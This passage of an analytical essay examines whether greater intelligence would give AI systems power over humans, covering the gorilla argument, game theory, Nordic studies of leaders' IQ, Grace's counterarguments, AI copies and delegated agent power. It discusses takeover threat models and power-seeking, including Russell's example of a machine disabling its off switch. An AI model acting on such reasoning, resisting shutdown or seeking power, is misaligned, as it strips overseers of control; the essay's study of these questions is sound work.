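- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

A simple calculation shows how much the first of these can matter. Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of experiments. If a machine thinks 1,000 times as fast, the thinking takes about two days, but the experiments still take four years, so the project finishes only 2.5 times as fast. Yudkowsky guessed that such a speedup for AI researchers might make progress 50 times as fast. For that to happen, experiments would have to take up only about 2 percent of the researchers' time before the speedup.

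A smarter mind might also need fewer experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts while using less than half as much computing power for experiments. If the machine in the example needed half as many experiments, the project would take two years.

Amodei thinks biology has a lot to gain from greater intelligence. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery per year, often a new technique. He thinks smarter researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to see how they could use it. This suggests that ideas can be a bottleneck as well as experiments, although such connections always look easier in hindsight.

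Amodei also expects a smarter mind to loosen some of the limits over time, for example by building a bigger particle accelerator or replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws will be bigger obstacles than Amodei expects. They disagree about how soon a better mind could use its abilities, which doesn't settle how good a mind could be.

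### Which tasks have room

Noahpinion quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who describes reasoning as a way to fill the gaps between known facts. Reasoning works extremely well in mathematics and programming, where people can check the answers, but it can't supply new facts. The table sorts tasks in a similar way.

| Task | Main limit | Room above the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Search and computing time | A lot |
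| Combining the results of a whole field of research | Memory and reading speed | A lot |
| Chess | Perfect play | Some, but less than the human range |
| Choosing experiments | Judgment and noisy results | Some, perhaps a lot |
| Curing diseases | Ideas at first, then experiments and trials | A lot, but slow to use |
| Forecasting elections | Missing data and chance | Probably little with the same information |
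| Forecasting the weather a month ahead | Chaos | Almost none |
| Choosing between equally simple theories that fit the same data | Missing data | None without new observations |

It is therefore very plausible that there is room above human performance in tasks that depend on search, memory or speed, which include much of mathematics, engineering and science. There is no such room in some kinds of prediction. This limit is a problem for Urban's picture, in which a higher step brings a huge advantage at everything, but less of a problem for Bostrom's definition, which allows a few exceptions.

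A small advantage in accuracy can still be worth a lot to someone who can use it repeatedly. Someone who wins 55 percent of even-money bets, instead of 50, has about a 99.9 percent chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets. One of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck probably helped too.

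## The argument from animals that intelligence gives power

A machine could be far better at mathematics and science than people are without having any power over them. According to the premise of Power, a large enough lead in thinking ability brings such power. People who defend it usually start with what humans have done to other animals.

### From gorillas to machines

Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence* describes the rise of humans from the other animals' side. Five million years ago, predators fought with teeth and claws, and their prey evolved shells, horns and poisons. Species eventually evolved a defense against every weapon, so none of them won. Then came the "Squishy Things", our ancestors, which had no armor, claws or venom. Their descendants built nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon, though nobody watching at the start would have expected them to make steel, since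 their fingers couldn't break a tree and their bodies weren't nearly hot enough to melt metal.

Yudkowsky is answering people who think an AI could do little over the internet unless someone built it a robot body. Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replies that guns didn't grow on trees. He is right that guns are a product of intelligence, but many people developed them over centuries. In any particular fight, a clever person without a gun will probably lose to a less clever person who has one.

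Bostrom made the same comparison in a radio interview, which appears in KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015). He said humans control the fate of gorillas because of human intelligence, not muscles or claws, and that machines more intelligent than us "could be very powerful relative to us". He describes more of the steps between intelligence and power in *Superintelligence*, where he argues that small changes in the brain let our ancestors think abstractly, share complex thoughts and accumulate knowledge. These abilities led to better technology and, especially after farming began, to larger populations, which produced more ideas.

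The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its usual name, the "gorilla problem". Russell (2019) writes in *Human Compatible* that around ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future except the one we allow them. The gorilla problem is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. Russell traces the fear back to 1847, when Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, warned that calculating machines might one day fix their own defects and produce ideas beyond human understanding. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* developed the theme in more depth, describing a country that destroys its machines before they can become its masters. Alan Turing mentioned the novel in 1951, when he said we should expect machines to take control at some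 stage.

We can write the argument in five steps:

1. What happens to gorillas and chimpanzees depends more on humans than on the apes.
2. Humans have this power because they are more intelligent than apes.
3. In general, much more intelligent beings have power over less intelligent ones.
4. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than people.
5. Those machines would have power over people.

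Hardly anyone disputes the first step, but supporters of the argument differ on the others. Bostrom says only that the machines "could" be powerful, and thinks people have the great advantage of making the first move, because they will build the machines. Russell goes further and writes that if your goal conflicts with a superintelligent machine's, "the machine gets what it wants and you don't." Yudkowsky relies most on the second step, using a very broad idea of intelligence that includes charisma.

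Carlsmith is the most cautious and calls the argument from apes "suggestive, but far from airtight". His main reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, while people can control much of how they build AI. He adds that this control may not be enough to get the results they want.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

The third step generalizes from a single species. The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers other cases where a smarter species lives alongside a less smart one. Chimpanzees share forests with leopards but don't control what happens to them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. Its author, who doesn't claim to be an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it.

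Other writers give similar examples. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, says that elephants haven't "won over gnats" in any sense.

Humans, chimpanzees, elephants, leopards, mice and gnats form 15 pairs of species. In the ten pairs that don't include humans, the smarter species doesn't control the other's fate, as far as we know. The five pairs that do include humans aren't five separate pieces of evidence, because humans are the more powerful species in all five. Even human control has limits, since people can struggle to keep mice out of their kitchens.

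These cases count against the claim that any advantage in intelligence brings control. They don't refute the weaker claim, which Grace accepts, that intelligence helps when other things are equal.

They also question the second step, since humans differ from other animals in more than intelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that humans aren't so squishy, because we throw better than any gorilla and can run long distances in the heat. A participant in the online discussion noted that elephants and killer whales also learn from each other, but their bodies may make it hard for them to discover fire or farming. Even a much more intelligent killer whale could have trouble making fire, because it lives underwater.

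An AI would have no hands, but it would start in a world full of people and machines that can act for it. Early humans had no such help, but they also didn't face opponents who understood what they were doing. People might foresee the danger from an AI and agree to prevent it, whereas lions couldn't foresee guns and agree to ban them.

### Whether another threshold lies above us

The usual reply to the leopard example is that intelligence brings great power only past some threshold. Chimpanzees and elephants are below it, so the differences between them hardly matter, but humans are above it. Participants disagree about what the threshold is. One suggests the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, perhaps something as simple as a bow and arrow. Another suggests shelter and food storage, and several suggest accumulating knowledge across generations.

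Any of these could explain why humans are the exception, but they change the third step of the argument to the claim that beings above the threshold have power over beings below it. Humans are already above it, so the step no longer shows what a more intelligent machine could do to us. The comparison with gorillas would apply only if there were a second threshold somewhere above humans. According to the post, there might be one, but there is no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident of it.

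One kind of evidence would be a specific ability that people lack, and an explanation of why it would make such a difference. One participant suggests the ability to make copies of oneself that share the same goals and update each other's memories. Another suggests speed, and imagines a person who wakes up for one day a month while everyone else lives normally. After a few waking days, this person would probably be overwhelmed by how much had changed.

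In that example, everyone else lives through about 30 days for each of the sleeper's. Computers could outpace us by a much larger factor. But the sleeper falls behind because the whole world moves on, including its factories and laboratories. A machine that only thought faster would still have to wait for the rest of the world. Speed would therefore be more likely to act as a threshold once machines also did most of the physical work.

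AI systems could provide another kind of evidence. Suppose researchers tested a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, on tasks where other agents try to stop them. If success rose sharply at some level of capability and then spread to many other tasks, that would suggest a threshold. Steady improvement would be evidence against a threshold in the tested range, but it couldn't rule out a higher one.

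Vinding, who argues that the leap from apes to modern humans can't happen again, worries that the comparison makes people focus on one AI suddenly pulling ahead and neglect slower changes in culture and institutions. But people could also lose power through slower changes. Human societies have conquered each other without any difference in their brains, so we might not be safe even if there is no second leap.

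### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "intelligence", which can mean success at achieving goals or skill at reasoning, such as drawing correct conclusions and solving problems.

Russell uses the first meaning. He defines humans and machines as intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Legg and Hutter's formula expresses the same idea mathematically. If intelligence means this, the third step is nearly true by definition, because a being that is much better than us at achieving its goals will usually achieve them, even when we want something else.

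The step still isn't quite certain, because a machine that succeeds in most situations might fail in a conflict with people who control its power supply. The definition also has drawbacks. A king gets much of what he wants because soldiers obey him, and by Russell's definition he would become less intelligent if they deserted. More importantly, we couldn't know how intelligent a machine was without knowing whether it would get its way, and we would learn very little about whether it would get its way from seeing it prove a famous theorem.

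If intelligence means reasoning skill, we can test machines for it, and they have done extremely well in mathematics. But then the third step is an empirical claim, which could be false. Someone might reason brilliantly and have no influence because nobody trusts them or gives them resources.

Arguments can switch from one meaning of intelligence to the other. Someone might cite AI's mathematical results to show that machines are becoming more intelligent than us, which is a claim about reasoning, and then say that more intelligent beings get their way, which is obvious only if intelligence means success at achieving goals. Noah Smith comes close to this when he moves from gold medals in mathematics to a warning about sleeping next to a tiger.

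Russell uses both meanings too. He writes that the programs that choose what people see on social media "aren't particularly intelligent" but affect the whole world because they influence billions of people. He thinks that, to get more clicks, they have learned to make users more predictable, partly by pushing them toward extreme views. If so, they achieve their objective very well and should count as fairly intelligent by his definition. Russell could reply that they achieve only one narrow objective, but his definition doesn't mention the range of objectives. His example also suggests that a simple program can have enormous influence if it is in the right position.

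Yudkowsky's argument in his essay depends mostly on the broad meaning of "intelligence". When people say that success takes more than intelligence, he replies that they talk as if charisma were in the kidneys instead of the brain. A reader asked whether everything that happens in the brain is therefore intelligence. If it is, then intelligence clearly gave humans their power, because it includes persuasion, cooperation and courage. But a machine that is superb at mathematics might lack some of these abilities. Yudkowsky could answer that he means a machine with all of them, but then we would need evidence about each one.

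In a letter to Scott Alexander, Steven Pinker similarly complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a "quantity of power" that they can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI's intelligence will exceed ours. This is a good defense of ranking the models, but he doesn't show how much power comes with a higher rank, which was the other half of Pinker's complaint.

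### Which abilities, and how they lead to control

David Chapman, who thinks humans gained their power late and through culture, also complains in *Better without AI* that writers on AI risk assume superintelligence would bring superpowers, and rarely examine which powers these would be or how they would work. He says the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from smarter brains, and he calls the role of intelligence in science and technology "mainly unknown".

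Bostrom can accept much of this, because his own account includes culture. But the more steps there are between a better brain and power over others, the less we can infer about a machine that has only the better brain.

Brock says that the gorilla example gives listeners "a picture of helplessness" without establishing which abilities would make us helpless. So he asks what those abilities are and how they would lead to power.

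Carlsmith had already done much of this in 2021. He uses "intelligence" as a loose label for abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and says that "very little will rest on the term". A footnote explicitly rules out the broader meaning of "achieving objectives", and readers who dislike the word may replace it with the list. He then describes a system with three properties:

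- It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- It makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world, to reach its objectives.
- Its model is good enough to show what it would gain from power. For example, it can work out what would happen if it had more computing power or stopped people from turning it off.

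AlphaGo has the second property but not the third, because its model covers only the Go board. The system doesn't have to be superintelligent or even match humans at everything.

According to Carlsmith, such a system might seek power because power is useful for almost any objective. Russell's example is a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would have a reason to disable the switch. It would have this reason without fearing anything, and Brock is right that resisting interruption wouldn't prove that a machine fears death.

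Carlsmith thinks people might therefore lose control of such systems, but that this is not inevitable. In 2021 he put the chance that this would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

His version doesn't rely on gorillas, but its first property covers only tasks that bring power, so it assumes part of the link between intelligence and power. We still have to ask which tasks those are and who gets the power. Hacking could give a machine direct control of other computers. A scientific discovery might instead benefit the company that owns the machine, or everyone who reads about it.

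Grace argues further that most people gain power by taking part in an economy, but an AI's wages would probably go to its owners. The AI might also lack legal rights, allies and people's trust. And humanity's most impressive achievements come from whole societies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that a machine somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

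This is a strong objection to fears about a single machine slightly above human level, but a weaker one to fears about millions of copies working together. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She says the outcome probably depends on how much thinking the systems do in total and how much of it they direct at taking power. If all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilizations.

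### A game that the better reasoner loses

In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell compares switching off a superintelligent machine to beating AlphaGo by simply putting stones on the right squares. In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and much better players nearly always win. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that most real conflicts differ because both sides can lose.

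The participant's example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. Suppose Ann and Ben both want something worth 4 points. If both yield, they share it. If only one fights, the fighter takes it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the 4 points or losing 10 through injury, for an average of (4 − 10) / 2 = −3.

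| | Ben yields | Ben fights |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 0, Ben 4 |
| Ann fights | Ann 4, Ben 0 | Ann −3, Ben −3 |

Animals can play this game without reasoning. If each animal inherits a habit of fighting or yielding, the two habits do equally well when 40 percent of the population fights, so aggressive animals don't drive out the peaceful ones.

This game is also known as Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose Ann is by far the better reasoner, but Ben throws his steering wheel out of the window where she can see it. He can no longer swerve, so Ann gets 0 if she swerves and −3 if she doesn't. However intelligent she is, she has no better reply than to swerve, which gives Ben 4. Ben's trick works only because Ann understands it, and he would gain nothing by committing himself if he knew that she wouldn't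 notice.

During the Cold War, some people used similar reasoning to argue for weapons that would retaliate automatically. An enemy might doubt that a human leader would order a pointless counterattack after the country had been destroyed, but would not doubt that a machine would launch one. In these cases a player wins by giving up an option, whereas we usually expect an agent that seeks power to keep as many options as it can.

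The example shows that better reasoning doesn't guarantee victory, but not that a better reasoner would usually lose. Ann might see the contest coming and throw out her own steering wheel first. A machine might also be better than people at making its commitments believable, for instance by letting others inspect its code. If both commit at the same moment, they crash.

Whether Ben's threat works also depends on how much Ann could lose in a fight. If an injury takes *c* points from her, fighting gives her an average of (4 − *c*) / 2, which is better than yielding whenever *c* is below 4. A machine with copies on many other computers might lose very little if people destroyed one of them, so it would have less reason to give way. Similarly, gorillas can't use Ben's threat on us because humanity would lose almost nothing if they won a fight. People still run the data centers and power plants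 that AI needs, so for now they could do much more harm to a machine in a fight than gorillas could do to us.

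## Evidence on intelligence and power among people and AI systems

If thinking ability brings power, the people who run countries and companies should be unusually intelligent. We can test this more directly than any claim about gorillas, because Sweden, Finland and Norway for decades gave most young men an intelligence test as part of conscription. Researchers have linked the scores to the men's later careers.

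### Politicians and chief executives

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used Swedish records of more than 200,000 people who ran for office between 1982 and 2010, along with military test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and male members of parliament 0.84, equal to IQs of about 110 and 113. If scores follow a bell curve, one man in five scores higher than the average male member of parliament.

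Family background explains only part of this lead. Elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, by a margin 70 percent as large as their lead over the population.

Military psychologists also interviewed recruits and gave them a leadership score, based on traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and the average man got 5.1 for thinking and 5.3 for leadership. These are the averages for men in several occupations in 2011:

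| | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Doctors have the highest cognitive scores in the table, but members of parliament make the laws doctors work under. Many doctors presumably never wanted to go into politics, so the table doesn't show how much intelligence helps people who seek power.

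Business offers a better comparison, because many lower-level managers would like to reach the top. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) compared 26,000 Swedish chief executives with 1.3 million men who had taken the same military tests. The median head of a large company, with assets of at least $1.3 billion, scored higher than 83 percent of men on the cognitive test. About 220,000 men in the sample still scored higher than he did.

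He ranked higher on the psychologists' assessment, above 92 percent of men, and was taller than 74 percent. In predicting who became a chief executive, a centimeter of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. When Adams and colleagues combined IQ, the assessment score and height, he was in the top 5 percent. But for every head of a large company, more than 100 men with a better combination of these traits worked in lower management.

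Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and 9.7 times as much after adjusting for the three traits. Among chief executives, the traits explained only about 9 percent of the variation in pay. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

### The highest earners

Income is a rough measure of power, but it covers far more people than high office does. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of 115. The top 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 percent, according to Linköping University (2023). The researchers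 suggested in a University of Amsterdam statement (2023) that luck probably plays a major role.

The plateau may be peculiar to the Swedish data. Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish men (*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, 2023) and found nearly the same curve for the lower 90 percent of earners, but above that it became steeper instead of flat. He could not explain the difference. He then studied records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that the curve is steepest at the top in both countries. Even in Sweden, Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose fairly steadily with their scores.

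The highest earners are probably somewhat brighter than the people just below them, but they are far from the brightest people in the country. If income depended on test scores alone, the top 1 percent of earners would also be the top 1 percent of scorers, with an average IQ of about 140. In Finland, only 29 percent of the top earners got the highest score on the nine-point scale. Low scores were much rarer among them, and the lowest scores were almost absent in both Finland and Norway. A man in these countries needs a fair amount of ability to earn a very high income, but even great ability doesn't ensure that he will.

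### Leaders who are too clever for their group

A very intelligent leader may even lose influence. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation above them, while anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential rival. In his model, a leader's influence is the share of the group that can follow minus the share that are rivals:

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

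Here z is how many standard deviations the leader is above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below the leader. Influence is greatest when z is 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2. For a group with an average IQ of 100, the percentages are:

| Leader's IQ | Can follow | Rivals | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.1 | 50.0 | −15.9 |
| 118 | 30.6 | 11.5 | 19.1 |
| 130 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
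| 145 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the model on 379 middle managers, mostly from multinational companies. About eight colleagues rated each manager's leadership, and 171 of the managers took a 12-minute intelligence test. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The model had predicted a peak at 124, but Antonakis and colleagues got that figure by assuming that the managers' subordinates, whom nobody tested, had an average IQ of about 106.

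The ratings measure how colleagues saw the managers, whose results might look different. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should cause fewer problems in a strategic role, where people judge a leader mainly on whether targets are met. Simonton's research on American presidents similarly found that the most brilliant tended to perform better in office but won their elections by the narrowest margins.

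A machine might not have this problem. The model assumes that clever leaders can't simplify their message without seeming condescending or unsophisticated. But a chatbot can explain the same plan differently to an engineer and a child, and neither needs to see the other's version.

### Beyond the human range

Someone who believes in Power can reply that all these studies compare people with people. Differences in walking speed explain little about which commuter gets to work first, because departure times matter more, but someone with a helicopter could beat them all. Similarly, intelligence might matter little between an IQ of 115 and one of 140 but be decisive between humans and a mind far outside their range.

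This is a fair objection to using the Nordic studies as evidence against Power, but it also applies to using them as evidence for it, even if the Finnish curve gets steeper at the top. A mind outside the human range might still depend on something it lacks, such as money, laboratories or people's permission.

Another limitation of the studies is that they measure only the leader's own intelligence, which may make thinking look less important than it is. Leaders also use the intelligence of their staff, such as a minister's doctors and economists or a chief executive's engineers. The total amount of good thinking a leader can direct may matter much more than the leader's own test score.

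### Grace's doubts about a decisive advantage

In her 2022 list of counterarguments, Grace distinguishes two ways superhuman AI might take control. It might do so quickly, through some extraordinary ability or a burst of self-improvement. Or it might gradually gather more power and resources than people have, because greater intelligence makes both easier to get.

Grace knows of no reason why greater intelligence must eventually outweigh the money, allies and trust that an AI might lack. She notes that elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than average, which fits the Swedish results. She also doubts that AI agents would be far ahead of people using equally advanced software with no goals of its own.

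To the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to mean much, she replies that the gap between the best and worst human chess players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and random moves. This shows that people can differ greatly at a particular skill, but not whether a machine's lead at the skills that bring power would be larger still.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer Grace point by point, arguing that existing work already deals with some of her objections and that others disappear if we change the argument for AI risk slightly. For example, a slightly superhuman AI might do best by working within human institutions, but they expect that a sufficiently capable one could eventually take over.

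That seems right if the rest of the world stays the same, but people will learn more about controlling AI and can use some AI systems to watch others, so the level of ability a machine needs to take over may keep rising. Whether machines reach that level depends on whether their ability rises faster than the level does, and neither side has shown which will rise faster.

Grace also objects that the argument seems to prove too much, and the same objection appears in a list by AI Impacts. Corporations can do things that no individual can, and their goals often differ from the public's, yet they haven't taken over the world. One answer is that corporations are made of people, who can quit, go on strike or report crimes to the police. Corporations also can't double their skilled staff overnight. Another answer is that corporations have sometimes taken a great deal of power. The East India Company,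 for example, had its own army and ruled much of India.

### Speed, numbers and copying

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity even if none of them was smarter than a capable person. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI would be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

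A smaller example shows how the numbers work. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model that thinks as well as a skilled professional but ten times as fast:

1,000,000 copies × 10 years of thinking per year = 10 million person-years per year

If the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people three years, it used 300,000 person-years. The copies would do that much thinking in 11 days. They wouldn't have a bomb by then, because much of the project's work was building factories and processing uranium.

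Speed and numbers also help in different ways. If a problem would take a person 20 years of thought, with each step depending on the one before, one copy of an AI system running at ten times human speed needs two years. Adding a million more copies doesn't make it faster, because they help only with work they can divide among themselves, such as checking millions of lines of code.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* copies each estimate a quantity and we take the average. If *r* is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the typical error of the average, as a fraction of one copy's error, is:

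√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If the copies' errors are independent, *r* is 0, and a million copies reduce the error to a thousandth of a single copy's. If *r* is 0.5, a million copies reduce it only to 71 percent, and a billion would do no better. A million people with different educations and experiences might therefore catch mistakes that all the copies miss.

Copying has other advantages, though. A developer can copy one good model within hours, and the copies might cooperate more easily than people because they could share the same goals. Models can already coordinate to some extent. After investigating an incident at OpenAI, the evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had worked together without anyone telling them to.

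None of this requires AI systems to be a step above humans on the intelligence staircase. People could follow the thoughts of any one copy, but they couldn't keep up with all the copies, which together would do ten million person-years of thinking a year.

### Power that people hand over

Voters elected the Swedish politicians, and owners or boards appointed many of the chief executives. Neither group got power by outwitting everyone else. People may likewise give power to an AI system that is useful and cheap, even if it isn't especially intelligent.

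This has already begun on a small scale. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects, without waiting for an instruction each time.

Access to one user's inbox and credit card gives an AI agent little power. But if ten million people let agents based on the same model spend up to $100 a month each, the agents could together direct up to a billion dollars a month. A slight bias in the model toward certain shops, or a flaw that criminals could exploit, would affect all ten million people at once, far more than any human assistant has ever worked for.

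People can take this kind of power back, at least at first. A user can disconnect an account in a minute, just as a board can dismiss a chief executive. Taking power back gets harder once a company has laid off its staff and nobody remembers how to do the work, or once every competitor uses agents and any firm that stops would fall behind. People could then depend on these systems even though they still have the legal right to switch them off.

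Delegated power also avoids Grace's objection that an AI may lack money, allies and legal rights, because an agent acting for a person can use that person's. The person's interests limit the agent only as long as the person notices what it is doing.

### Small economic effects so far

If more thinking quickly brought more influence over the world, we might expect to see the effect in the economy by now. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems and can choose some experiments more efficiently than human experts. But in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, from November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Even that gain comes from spending on AI rather than from work done by AI. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable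 and not large".

One explanation is that other parts of the work become bottlenecks. Suppose AI could do a tenth of all the work in an economy instantly and for free, and the people who used to do it moved to the remaining nine-tenths. Output would rise by about 11 percent (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). Making the AI a thousand times more intelligent wouldn't increase that figure unless it could also take over some of the other work.

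Slow adoption would reduce the gain further. If only a fifth of the economy used the AI, output would rise by about 2 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies such as electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working, which took decades.

A third possibility is that the marginal returns to intelligence are low in much of what people do. More thinking would do little to help a nurse turn a patient over in bed, for example.

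These explanations lead to different forecasts. If slow adoption is the main limit, the effects should keep growing for years even if the models stop improving. If physical work is the main limit, the effects should jump when robots become good enough to do it. If the returns to intelligence are low, the effects should stay small even after most companies use AI. The data so far can't distinguish between the three, partly because the most capable models are only months old.

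Modest economic effects are also weak evidence of how much power AI systems have. Nuclear weapons add very little to a country's GDP but a great deal to its power over other countries. An AI system that could break into other computers might have considerable power before it had raised anyone's productivity. Better evidence of delegated power would be how much money and how many accounts agents control, and how often their users overrule them.
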